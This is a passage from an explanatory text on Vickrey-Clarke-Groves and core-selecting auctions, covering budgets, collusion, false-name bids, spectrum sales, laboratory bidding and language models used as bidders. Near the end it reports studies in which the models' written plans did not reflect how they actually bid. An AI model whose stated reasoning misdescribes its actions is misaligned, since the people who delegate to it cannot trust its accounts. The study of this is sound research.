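A bidder's reported value determines only when they leave the auction. Leaving early means missing units priced below their value, and staying too long risks buying units priced above it. With unlimited budgets, the auction produces the VCG outcome.

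But if budgets are private, Alice can gain by claiming a budget of 11. She then demands two units until the price reaches 5.50, so Bob pays 5.50 for his unit and has only 8.50 left. Alice gets the last unit for 8.50 instead of 9, within her real budget.

### Why private budgets rule out a solution

Dobzinski and colleagues consider bidders whose values and budgets are both private. They prove that, with at least two identical units and two bidders, no deterministic mechanism can be truthful, individually rational and always Pareto-optimal without the seller paying out money overall.

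They first show that, with two bidders and known budgets, the clinching auction is essentially the only mechanism with these properties. If the lower value per unit is at most the smaller budget divided by the number of units, the bidder with the higher value must win everything and pay the other's value for each unit. Otherwise, the bidder with the larger budget must win at least one unit, priced at the smaller budget divided by the number of units, which is 10/2 = 5 in the example. Removing this unit and its price leaves the same problem with one fewer unit, so the argument can be repeated until one unit is left. A mechanism for private budgets would also have to be truthful when budgets are known, so it would have to produce the clinching outcome, and Alice could manipulate it as before.

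The theorem does not rule out every truthful and Pareto-optimal auction. Such auctions exist for bidders who each want only one item. For a good that the seller can divide into any fractions, *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) shows that bidders never gain by understating their budgets, and uses this to construct a randomised mechanism that is truthful and Pareto-optimal when budgets are private.

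Even when budgets are public, the same properties can conflict in richer settings. Lavi and May, in *A Note on the Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Pareto-Optimality*, prove this for two bidders and two identical items that may be complements. *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope* (2012) finds a conflict for identical items even if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (2012) shows that the properties are also incompatible for different items, by considering a bidder who overstates the value of one item and understates the value of another.

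Pareto optimality is also a weak goal. If nobody had any money, every way of handing out all the units would be Pareto-optimal, including giving them to the people who value them least. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) adds that organisers rarely care about Pareto optimality alone, and that with only one suitable auction they have little room to pursue other aims. The clinching auction does raise reasonable revenue when there are many units and no bidder dominates. Dobzinski and colleagues compare its revenue with that of a seller who knows all the values and budgets and sets the best single price. With 1,000 units and ten bidders, none of whom would buy more than a fifth of the units at that price, the auction earns at least 79% as much.

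### Bid forms with no place for a budget

The OR and XOR languages have no field for a spending limit. A bidder who values two units at 20 but has only 10 may therefore bid 10 for one unit XOR 10 for both. A bidder who values one unit at 10 and has no use for a second would submit the same bid. The organiser cannot tell the two apart, and may give the second unit to a rival who values it at 3, even though the budget-limited bidder values it at 10 and could have paid for it. An organiser who later used these bids to estimate the value of larger bundles would also get figures that are too low.

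Adding a budget field lets the organiser distinguish the two bidders and run a clinching auction. Dobzinski and colleagues point to Google's and Yahoo's advertising auctions, where budgets are an important part of a bid and may mean more to advertisers than an abstract value per click. But bidders may have reason to misstate their budgets, as Alice did. The field is most useful when the organiser can check the stated budget, for example by requiring a deposit or a bank guarantee for the full amount.

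## Low revenue, collusion and false identities

A VCG auction can raise no money even when every bidder reports honestly and can pay their full value. For example, two bidders who together displace a third may each owe nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this problem serious enough to rule out VCG for most practical sales.

### Two licences for nothing

Suppose a government offers two radio licences to three operators. National will pay up to $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. North and South will each pay up to $2 billion for one licence and have no use for a second. The efficient outcome gives one licence to North and one to South, for a total value of $4 billion.

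Without North, the highest total value would be $2 billion, whether National took both licences or South took one. With North present, the other bidders still get $2 billion in value, all of it South's. North pays the difference, 2 − 2 = 0. By the same calculation South also pays nothing, so the government gives both licences away. If it had sold them as a single lot, all three operators would have been willing to pay $2 billion.

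North and South together deprive National of something worth $2 billion. But VCG charges each of them only for the loss it adds given the other's presence, which is zero, so neither pays. Advertising auctions can also have equilibria in which nobody pays, but those involve advertisers withholding bids rather than bidding honestly, as everyone does here.

Revenue can rise when a bidder leaves. If South withdraws, North and National tie, and the winner pays $2 billion. A seller who has seen the bids could therefore profit by disqualifying South. Day and Milgrom point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (2007) that sellers often make their final check of bidders' qualifications after the bidding, as in US spectrum auctions.

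### Winning by collusion or under two names

Now suppose that North and South each value a licence at only $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, National wins the pair for $1 billion. But if North and South each bid $2 billion, they win one licence each and pay nothing, as before. Total value falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

Each depends on the other to bid high. If North bid $2 billion and South bid honestly, both would still win, but North would pay 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. But once both have agreed to bid high, neither can gain by breaking the agreement.

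A single firm can do the same by bidding under two names. Suppose North and South are one firm that values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. If it bids honestly, it loses to National. If it registers under two names and bids $2 billion for one licence under each, it wins both and pays nothing. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each bidder submits only one report.

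Bidders who would win with honest bids can also gain by using false names. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, gives an example with three items that two bidders want only as a set. One values the set at $3 and the other at $2, so the first wins and pays $2. If the first bidder uses three names and bids $1 for a different item under each, that bidder wins all three items and pays nothing.

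Checking identities may not be enough to prevent this. Day and Milgrom report that AT&T, T-Mobile, Sprint and other large companies have sometimes had contracts with, or financial interests in, several bidders in the same US spectrum auction.

VCG payments can also discourage useful mergers. Suppose North and South again value a licence at $2 billion each, and the two licences would be worth $4 billion plus *X* to a merged firm. As separate bidders, they pay nothing and gain $4 billion between them. A merged firm would have to pay $2 billion, because it alone would displace National. They therefore gain from merging only if *X* is more than $2 billion, and would forgo a merger that created $1.5 billion of value.

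### When the licences are substitutes

All these problems disappear if National values each licence at $1 billion, whether or not it has the other. The table compares the two cases.

| | National wants only the pair | National values each licence at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue when North and South value a licence at $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| Revenue if South then leaves | $2 billion | $1 billion |
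| North and South value a licence at $0.5 billion but bid $2 billion | each gains $0.5 billion | each loses $0.5 billion |
| One firm values the pair at $1 billion and bids $2 billion under each of two names | gains $1 billion | loses $1 billion |
| Extra value that makes a merger profitable | more than $2 billion | any |

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the items are substitutes for every bidder, an extra bidder never lowers revenue, losing bidders cannot profit by misreporting together, and no bidder gains by bidding under several names.

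This happens because a bidder's gain under VCG equals the amount it adds to the best total. When National wants only the pair, South adds nothing if National is its only rival, but $2 billion if North also bids. North and South therefore gain $2 billion each, although together they raise the total by only $2 billion.

When the items are substitutes for every bidder, the amount a bidder adds to the total value never rises as more rivals join. A new bidder takes some of the items, which affects the others like a price rise on those items. They then want the remaining items at least as much as before, so the next bidder to arrive displaces at least as much value. As a result, the combined gains of any group of bidders never exceed what the group adds to the total value.

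Such an outcome is in the core, meaning that no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that would leave all of them better off. The zero-revenue outcome is not in the core, because National could offer the seller $1 billion for both licences, and National and the seller would both gain. Ausubel and Milgrom use the core to test whether revenue is competitive. They prove that when the VCG outcome is not in the core, the seller earns less than at any core outcome.

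When items are substitutes, a merged firm never pays more than the separate firms would have paid for the same items, so mergers can be too attractive instead. If the two highest bidders for a single item merge, the price falls to the third-highest bid.

### Why one exception is enough

A single bidder who sees the items as complements can bring the problems back, even if every other bidder has very simple preferences. Suppose National again wants only the pair, at $2 billion. North values each licence at $1 billion, whether or not it has the other. If National is the only other bidder, North's total value ties National's at $2 billion, so North gains nothing.

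Now South joins the auction. It values licence A at $1.5 billion and has no use for B. The best outcome gives A to South and B to North, for a total value of $2.5 billion. South pays 2 − 1 = $1 billion and North pays 2 − 1.5 = $0.5 billion. South's entry cuts revenue from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. If South is a false identity used by North, North gets both licences for $1.5 billion and gains $0.5 billion.

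Ausubel and Milgrom show that if a bidder's valuation violates the substitutes condition, there are rivals with additive valuations whose presence puts the VCG outcome outside the core. The proof uses at most four bidders. An organiser who cannot rule out that even one bidder sees some items as complements therefore cannot guarantee competitive revenue.

The theorem does not show how large or how common the shortfall is. In the earlier auction where bidder 3 wanted only the pair, bidder 3 offered 10 but revenue was only 9, so the VCG outcome was slightly outside the core.

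### Forbidding complements in the bids

An organiser might try to avoid these problems by accepting only bids that treat the items as substitutes. If each bidder can submit only one price per licence, the VCG auction becomes two separate second-price auctions. Neither a bid under a second name nor an extra bidder can lower the price in either auction.

But National still needs both licences and, like bidder 3 under the same form, risks paying for a single one it can't use. If it stays out to avoid this risk, North and South again pay nothing. If each of them values a licence at only $0.5 billion, total value is $1 billion instead of $2 billion. This is the same result as under collusion, although nobody has colluded. The outcome is in the core according to the bids, but National and the seller would prefer a deal with each other.

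The organiser could instead sell the licences only as a pair. In the original example this raises $2 billion and makes false names useless, but total value falls from $4 billion to $2 billion.

### Core-selecting payments

A third approach is to accept package bids and change the payments. A core-selecting auction chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, as VCG does, but sets payments high enough that the outcome is in the core, judged by the reported values. In the original example, let *p*ₙ and *p*ₛ be the payments of North and South, in billions of dollars.

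- National and the seller could create a value of 2 by trading with each other, so the seller must receive at least that much: *p*ₙ + *p*ₛ ≥ 2.
- National, South and the seller could also create 2 without North. At present they get the revenue plus South's gain, or *p*ₙ + *p*ₛ + (2 − *p*ₛ), so *p*ₙ must be at least 0.
- By the same reasoning, *p*ₛ must be at least 0.
- Neither winner may pay more than its bid of 2.

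The lowest payments that satisfy these conditions total $2 billion, which North and South could split in any way. A common rule picks the split nearest to the VCG payments, which are both zero, so North and South pay $1 billion each.

The rule works the same way when the winners' VCG payments differ. In the earlier three-bidder auction, they were 5 and 4, but bidder 3's offer requires a total of 10. The nearest payments with that total are 5.5 and 4.5. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) also describes a rule that takes the core payments with the lowest total and picks those nearest to zero. Here it would charge each winner 5.

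### Why bidders shade their bids

Under these rules, a winner's own bid can affect its price. If North bids $1 billion instead of $2 billion, both regional operators still win. South's VCG payment rises to $2 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion, while North's remains zero. The remaining $1 billion needed to match National's bid is split equally, so North pays $0.5 billion and South pays $1.5 billion, instead of $1 billion each. But if both operators lower their bids and the total falls below National's bid, National wins.

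Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, calculate how far bidders would depart from honest bidding. In their model, the values of North and South are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and National's value for the pair is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If National wins, it pays the sum of the other two bids, so it bids honestly. North, with value *v*, chooses its bid *b* as follows.

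1. Raising the bid by a tiny amount *ε* turns a loss into a win with probability *ε*/2. North then pays its own bid and gains *v* − *b*, so the expected benefit is *ε*(*v* − *b*)/2.
2. The higher bid also raises North's payment by *ε*/2 whenever National's bid lies between North's bid and the sum of the two regional bids. If South bids *m* on average, this has probability *m*/2, so the expected cost is *εm*/4.
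3. At the best bid, the benefit equals the cost, which gives *b* = *v* − *m*/2. If *v* is less than *m*/2, North bids zero.
4. South reasons in the same way, so *m* must be the average of such bids. The solution is *m*/2 = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

Both regional operators therefore bid about 0.17 below their value. Average welfare is 98% of its level under VCG, and average revenue is 91%. Outcomes are also on average 26% further from the core than under VCG, when Goeree and Lien measure the distance using true values. The rule is meant to raise revenue and produce core outcomes, but in this model it does worse than VCG at both. The result depends on the model. Goeree and Lien cite work by Ausubel and Baranov in which the core-selecting rule does better than VCG if the regional operators' values are sufficiently correlated.

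### When core outcomes and honest bidding are compatible

Goeree and Lien also prove a more general result, assuming that bidders' private information is independent. If an auction's equilibrium outcomes are always in the core according to bidders' true values, every bidder must gain exactly what they would gain under VCG. So if VCG outcomes are not always in the core, no auction can guarantee core outcomes in equilibrium.

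1. A core outcome is efficient and never gives a bidder more than their VCG gain. If it did, the seller and the other bidders could do better without that bidder.
2. By the envelope theorem, every efficient auction in which a bidder with no value for anything gains nothing must give each bidder the same gain on average.
3. A gain that is never above the VCG gain, and equals it on average, must equal it in practically every case.

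The theorem covers every equilibrium in which bidders know only the distribution of their rivals' values, so giving up dominant strategies does not help. If bidders may value items independently of each other, an auction that always produces core outcomes exists only if the items are substitutes for every possible bidder.

### The designers' case

Day and Milgrom accept that core-selecting auctions are not truthful, but argue that a designer should weigh incentives against other aims instead of always putting them first. They also prove several results in favour of these auctions.

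An efficient auction is core-selecting if and only if no bidder can gain more by using false names than it would gain under VCG. In a core-selecting auction, the firm that bid $2 billion under each of two names would pay $2 billion in total for licences worth $1 billion to it. If the auction also picks the core outcome with the lowest revenue, higher bids never reduce revenue, so the seller has no reason to disqualify any bidder.

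Among core-selecting auctions, the ones that leave bidders as well off as possible also give them the least to gain by misreporting. Even a bidder who knows everyone's bids can gain no more than it would under VCG. North would gain $2 billion under VCG and gains $1 billion when it pays $1 billion, so misreporting can add at most $1 billion to its gain. If the VCG outcome is in the core, these auctions choose it and truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium.

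When bidders know each other's values, some equilibria also produce competitive revenue. North and South can each bid and pay $1 billion if the auctioneer breaks the tie with National in their favour. Goeree and Lien reply that bidders in most real auctions keep their values secret. They also cite Erdil and Klemperer's finding that bidders always have an incentive to make small misreports, even when the rule limits the gain from large ones.

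*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* gives regulators a reason to use core-selecting rules anyway, which is that no group of losing bidders can point to its actual bids and complain that it offered more than the winners paid.

### Combinatorial clock auctions

Several governments have used core-selecting payments in the combinatorial clock auction. In this two-stage format, operators first name packages at rising prices and then submit sealed package bids. The regulator accepts at most one bid from each operator, from either stage, and charges core-selecting payments based on the losing bids.

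Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, used this format in 2013 to sell 4G spectrum. Myers (2023), who oversaw economic analysis for Ofcom's auctions, describes the rules and results in *Spectrum Auctions*. An operator's choices in the first stage limited its later bids. For example, if an operator switched to a smaller package when the larger one cost £100 million more, it could not later bid over £100 million more for the larger package than for the smaller one.

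The format normally sets little or no limit on how many packages an operator can bid on in the second stage, but operators bid on only a small fraction of the possible packages. Vodafone submitted 94 bids in that stage and Telefónica 11. Myers says the lists are short partly because it is difficult to work out reliable values for many packages. Short lists can make the outcome less efficient, because the regulator cannot choose a combination that includes a package nobody bid on.

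Short bid lists can also lower prices. If National forgot to bid for the pair in the original example, North and South would pay nothing even under a core-selecting rule. In the UK auction, the winning bids totalled £5,249 million, and the packages would have cost £4,046 million at the final first-stage prices, but the winners paid £2,341 million. Myers explains that missing bids contributed to the gap, and that nearly all the package prices were partly based on the reserve prices, the minimums Ofcom had set.

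Core payments do not ensure that operators pay similar prices for similar licences. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two bidders compete for two identical items. The first bids 12 for one and 13 for both, while the second bids 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, but the first pays 20 − 12 = 8 and the second pays 13 − 12 = 1. These payments are already in the core, so a core-selecting rule leaves them unchanged. Myers reports large price differences of this kind in some auctions in Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

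The same example shows how one bidder can raise another's price. If the first bidder offered 19 for both items instead of 13, the allocation and its own payment would stay the same, but the second bidder would pay 7 instead of 1. Raising a losing bid risks winning with it, but the first stage gives operators information about which bids are safe. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, find a wide range of ex post equilibria in which operators ask for more or less than they want, or bid to harm rivals.

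### Why some regulators chose other formats

Operators had complained about the combinatorial clock auction for years. The 2012 trade article *Is time is running out for the Combinatorial Clock Auction format?* reports that several speakers at an industry forum in Munich criticised it.

An operator does not know what it will pay if it wins, because the price depends on rivals' sealed bids. This makes bidding harder for a company with a fixed budget. Operators also have to trust the regulator to calculate the price correctly.

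The main argument for the format is that it protects operators who need several licences together. DotEcon, an economic consultancy, recommended it to the Irish regulator for a sale of regional licences in small blocks, which bidders would need to combine. An operator that wants national coverage can bid for all the regions without the risk of winning only some of them.

Where bidders have less need to combine licences, regulators can use simpler formats. In 2018 and 2021, Ofcom raised prices in rounds, took separate bids for each type of licence and charged winners what they had bid. Austria used a combinatorial clock auction for a sale of several frequency bands, but chose a simple clock auction without package bids in 2019. In a 2022 consultation, the Austrian regulator RTR again suggested a simple clock auction for one scenario, unless bidders were likely to gain a great deal from combining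 regions or to try to drive up each other's prices.

These simpler formats give operators a reason to ask for fewer licences so that prices stop rising sooner. Denmark and Norway have tried a compromise that keeps package bids but charges winners what they bid.

### Rothkopf's other objections

Several of Rothkopf's thirteen objections concern problems covered earlier, such as long reports, hard computations, budgets and deficits. Others apply even to the sale of a single item.

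As in advertising auctions, bidders who expect to lose may not bother to bid. Suppose one bidder's value is between 0 and 10 and another's is between 5 and 10. The first bidder knows that any bid below 5 will lose, so if bidding costs even a little, they stay out whenever their value is below 5. Average revenue then falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

Collusion is also easier to sustain under VCG than when winners pay their own bids. Suppose two bidders value an item at $100 and $90, and the first bribes the second to bid only $10. In a second-price auction, the first still bids $100, so the second cannot gain by breaking the deal. If winners paid their own bids, the first would have to bid about $10 to get the same price, and the second could then take the item for $11.

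Honest bids can also reveal information that hurts the bidder. If a builder bids its true cost of $100 million for a public project and the next bid is $150 million, its suppliers and unions learn that it will make a $50 million profit. Builders who expect others to take part of that profit will bid above their cost. Public bids can embarrass governments as well. New Zealand sold spectrum by second-price auction, and one firm that had bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000.

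An auction that is truthful on its own may not be truthful when other auctions follow it. In an example from Juda, a concrete mixer needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000. With second-price auctions on Monday and Tuesday, the mixer's best bid on Monday depends on how much competition it expects on Tuesday.

Rothkopf does not rank the objections, because their importance depends on the setting. In 2007, he knew of no commercial use of VCG beyond simple second-price auctions and sales of identical items at a single market-clearing price. Google and Facebook later adopted versions of it for advertising. An advertiser who wants only one position sees the positions as substitutes, so the revenue problem in the licence example does not arise. The problem can arise when ads differ in size, because two small ads that together displace a large one play the same role as North and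 South.

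## Testing whether bidders report truthfully and the rules are carried out

A dominant strategy helps only if bidders recognise it and trust the organiser to follow the rules. Laboratory experiments can test whether bidders recognise it, because the experimenter tells each participant what the prize is worth to that participant and pays the winner that amount minus the auction price. When truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, any bid that differs from the assigned value is a mistake.

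### Overbidding in sealed auctions

People often make this mistake when a single item is for sale, usually by bidding too much. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, cite a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin with sealed second-price auctions, in which 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below.

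Overbidding usually does the bidder no harm, which may be why people keep doing it. A bidder who values an item at 10 and bids 11 loses money only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 11.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, compared the sealed second-price auction with an ascending auction, using 144 students in groups of four. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of the sealed auction, and the other eighteen played ten rounds of the ascending auction. In both formats, the winner pays the amount at which the last rival gives up, but students followed the dominant strategy significantly more often in the ascending auction. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, only about half of the bids in the sealed auction were truthful, and about 40% were too high.

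The difference persisted when Li added a secret surcharge of up to $3 to the price, which made both formats unfamiliar. It also appeared in a task without bidding, in which four students divided four cash prizes. Students made fewer mistakes when they took turns picking a prize than when they ranked all four in advance.

### Why honesty is not obvious in a sealed VCG auction

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at every point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

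The ascending auction passes this test. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder. If the price is 7, leaving gains them nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 can't do worse. Once the price is above 10, staying can't gain them anything, so they should leave.

A sealed second-price auction fails the test. For a bidder who values the item at 10, the worst result of bidding 10 is losing, with a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 11 is winning for almost nothing, with a gain of nearly 10. Bidding 10 is still at least as good as bidding 11 against any particular set of rival bids, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

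A sealed VCG auction of several items fails for the same reason. Bidder 1 in the three-bidder auction values A at 6, B at 4 and the pair at 9. An honest report may win nothing if rivals bid high enough, while a report that overstates A at 7 may win the pair for free, a gain of 9, if nobody else bids. The proof of truthfulness shows that overstating has no advantage only when both reports face the same rival bids.

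Running a VCG auction in rounds doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the iterative auctions described earlier, honest answers are an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, so they can't be obviously dominant. Li points instead to posted prices and to clock auctions like the one the FCC used to buy broadcasting rights. Both are obviously strategy-proof but may not reach the efficient outcome.

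Even an obviously dominant strategy can be hard to find. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, give the example of chess. If White can always force a win, a winning strategy is obviously dominant, but finding it requires planning many moves ahead. They therefore grade mechanisms by how far ahead a participant must plan. An ascending auction requires planning one move ahead, while a posted price requires none because the buyer makes a single choice.

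The way an auction presents information also matters. Using published results, Shah and colleagues estimate that the average error in people's bids is 9.3% of the average truthful bid in sealed second-price auctions, 5.8% in ascending auctions that hide when rivals leave, and 3.5% in those that show it. Both ascending formats are obviously strategy-proof, so Li's theory doesn't explain the difference between them. In one of the experiments behind these estimates, some people submitted sealed bids and then watched them being carried out as the price rose. After a few rounds, they did almost as well as people who bid live without seeing rivals leave. An organiser who needs sealed bids may therefore get part of the benefit of an ascending auction by changing the display.

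### Bidding on too few packages

Overbidding may be less of a problem when several items are for sale. In a 2010 laboratory comparison by Chen and Takeuchi, most bidders in a sealed VCG auction that allowed package bids offered their true values or less. But bidders in such auctions also have to choose which packages to bid on.

Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, tested three formats that governments had used or considered for spectrum sales, including a combinatorial clock auction. In all three, most bidders picked a small number of packages early and stuck to them. Limiting their bids in this way caused more inefficiency than the bidders' strategies or the auction rules did. None of the formats was VCG, but bidders in a VCG auction with many items also have to choose which packages to value.

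A single omission can change the outcome even if every submitted price is honest. Suppose bidder 2 in the three-bidder auction reports 5 for A and 8 for the pair, but forgets to report 5 for B. The highest reported total from splitting the items between two bidders is now 9, so bidder 3 wins the pair with a bid of 10. Total value falls from 11 to 10, and bidder 2 misses out on a gain of 1.

A short list does no harm if it contains the right packages. In *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom show that when prices guide bidders over several rounds, the allocation is efficient if bidders bid aggressively on certain relevant packages and losing bidders bid up to their limits. For bidder 2, B is such a package. Prices or questions that draw a bidder's attention to such packages may therefore help more than letting bidders submit another thousand bids.

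### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues had five language models bid in seven auction formats to see whether simulated bidders could replace human bidders in some experiments. The table gives the average error of four of the models, measured as before.

| Format | People (estimated) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, winner pays own bid | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
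| Sealed second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Sealed second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Ascending, exits hidden | 5.8% | 0.5% | too few bids | 1.3% | no bids |
| Ascending, exits shown | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | too few bids | no bids |

Like people, the first three models made larger errors when winners paid their own bids than in second-price auctions, and smaller errors in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones. But their errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low.

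In the ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, stated the dominant strategy but never completed the bidding. It bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions, which shows that a more capable model can be a worse stand-in for people because it doesn't make their mistakes. A fifth model, the small Llama-3-8B, made large errors and reversed the human ranking of the sealed formats. Shah and colleagues recommend using such simulations to rank formats, but not to predict how far or in which direction people will deviate.

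Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, study how language models themselves bid. Four models competed in groups of three for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. In sealed second-price auctions, GPT-4o bid an average of $3.30 below its value, and Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below. When the auction used a rising price instead, these gaps shrank to $0.50 and $0.30.

They also kept the sealed format and changed only the instructions. The table gives the average distance between a bid and the value.

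| Added instruction | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Request to think about what rivals will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Instruction to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

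The first two improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 instructions tested. Zhu and colleagues note that more capable models already bid close to their values, which leaves little room for improvement.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to their bids. The statement about winning and paying improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned one from 2% to 43%, but did not detectably improve the bids. Someone who delegates bidding to a language model should therefore test it on values they know and check the bids it submits.

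### Preferences that change with the prompt

Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that VCG fails for language models because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo claims as a theorem that, for some choice of prompts, truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

Suppose an agent's current prompt leads it to value outcome *a* at 10 and *b* at 6, while another prompt would lead it to value them at 2 and 12. The other participants together value *a* at 5 and *b* at 0. The organiser chooses *a* if the agent reports its current values and *b* if it reports the values it would have under the other prompt.

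| | Outcome | Pivot payment | Gain | Payment in Guo's proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports current values | *a* | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reports the other prompt's values | *b* | 5 | 1 | −5 | 11 |

The false report benefits the agent only under the formula in Guo's proof, which has the opposite sign to the pivot payment. The formula pays the agent 5 for making the others 5 worse off, instead of charging it 5. With the correct sign, a false report can never help the agent, because Guo's proof keeps the agent's actual valuation fixed when the agent lies, and the ordinary proof of truthfulness covers that case.

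The remaining objection is that a participant may not have a single valuation. If the prompt changes the agent's values, reporting the current ones is still best according to those values, but it may not be best for the firm that employs the agent. The firm then has a measurement problem. If the agent's report differs from the firm's values by at most *d* for every outcome, the earlier bound implies that the firm ends up at most 2*d* short of its best possible result.

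Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead. These make the right choice easier to recognise, but they also assume that the participant's preferences don't change. An agent whose values might change between decisions may even be safer with one sealed report than with many rounds, since Guo's bound on such errors grows with the number of decision points.

### A seller who invents a bid

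Suppose the highest bid in a sealed second-price auction is 10 and the next is 8. The seller should charge 8, but could claim that somebody else bid 9.90 and charge that. The winner sees only their own bid and the price, so they cannot tell that the claim is false.

In a VCG auction of several items, one invented bid can raise several prices at once. In the three-bidder auction, the winners pay 5 for A and 4 for B. If the seller invents a fourth bidder who offers 10.90 for the pair, the same bidders win, but they pay 5.90 and 4.90. Revenue rises from 9 to 10.80. Bidders who expect this will assume they pay roughly what they bid, so they will bid less.

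Li considers an organiser who talks to each participant privately and can make only promises that the participant could catch them breaking. Such promises are enough to support a rule for choosing outcomes exactly when some obviously strategy-proof mechanism implements it. In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 does best by staying until the price reaches 10, even if some of the rivals don't exist. But the seller can still invent rivals to raise the price.

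Mohammad Akbarpour and Li later called an auction credible if the seller cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. Cheating in an ascending auction is risky because the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the last rival leaves at 6. If the seller pretends that a rival remains and raises the price to 7, the bidder stays with probability 3/4, so the seller expects 5.25 instead of a certain 6. If the last rival had left at 2, raising the price to 5 would increase expected revenue, so the seller should announce 5 as the minimum price from the start. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller has already seen the highest bid and takes no such risk.

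Akbarpour and Li consider revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Among these, the only credible sealed-bid auction is the one where the winner pays their own bid, and the only credible truthful auction is the ascending one. An organiser who wants both sealed bids and truthful reporting therefore needs outside safeguards, such as an independent party that receives the bids and verifies the bidders' identities.

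### What machine-checked proofs establish

Bidders may also doubt that a complicated mechanism is truthful. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) suggest giving bidders a formal proof that a small, independent program can check, so that they have to trust only the checker. Published proofs can contain mistakes that readers miss. In 2019, for example, Li corrected a rare case in a theorem about which mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof.

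In *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) wrote such proofs for VCG in Coq, a program for constructing and checking proofs. They began while trying to build a VCG auction for a blockchain. They proved that the general mechanism is truthful, never pays participants and never charges them more than their value. They also proved that a faster algorithm for search advertising corresponds to the general mechanism, so the algorithm is truthful too.

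The proofs assume whole-number bids, a finite set of outcomes and a single best outcome, so they do not cover ties. The general version also defines the chosen outcome as the exact maximum, so it guarantees nothing about a solver that stops early. A proof about code also cannot establish that the organiser runs that code, that the bids come from real and separate bidders, or that the bidders can afford to pay.

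### Checks on the bid data

An organiser or auditor can look for the following signs of trouble, each of which may also have an innocent explanation.

- Bidders price only a few packages, or leave out small variations on the packages they win. The auction may have missed a better allocation.
- Many bids sit exactly at a price cap, or many bidders use every bid the rules allow. The bid form is probably stopping them from reporting their values.
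- A bidder offers the same amount for one unit as for two. They may have reached a spending limit.
- Several winners bid far more than in comparable sales but pay almost nothing. They may be colluding, or may be one firm under several names.
- Losing bids repeatedly fall just below the level at which they would have won, especially if they come from bidders who never win. Someone may be placing them to raise prices.
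- A second solver, given the stored bids, finds a better allocation or different payments. A negative pivot payment, or one above the winner's bid, also points to an error in the calculation.
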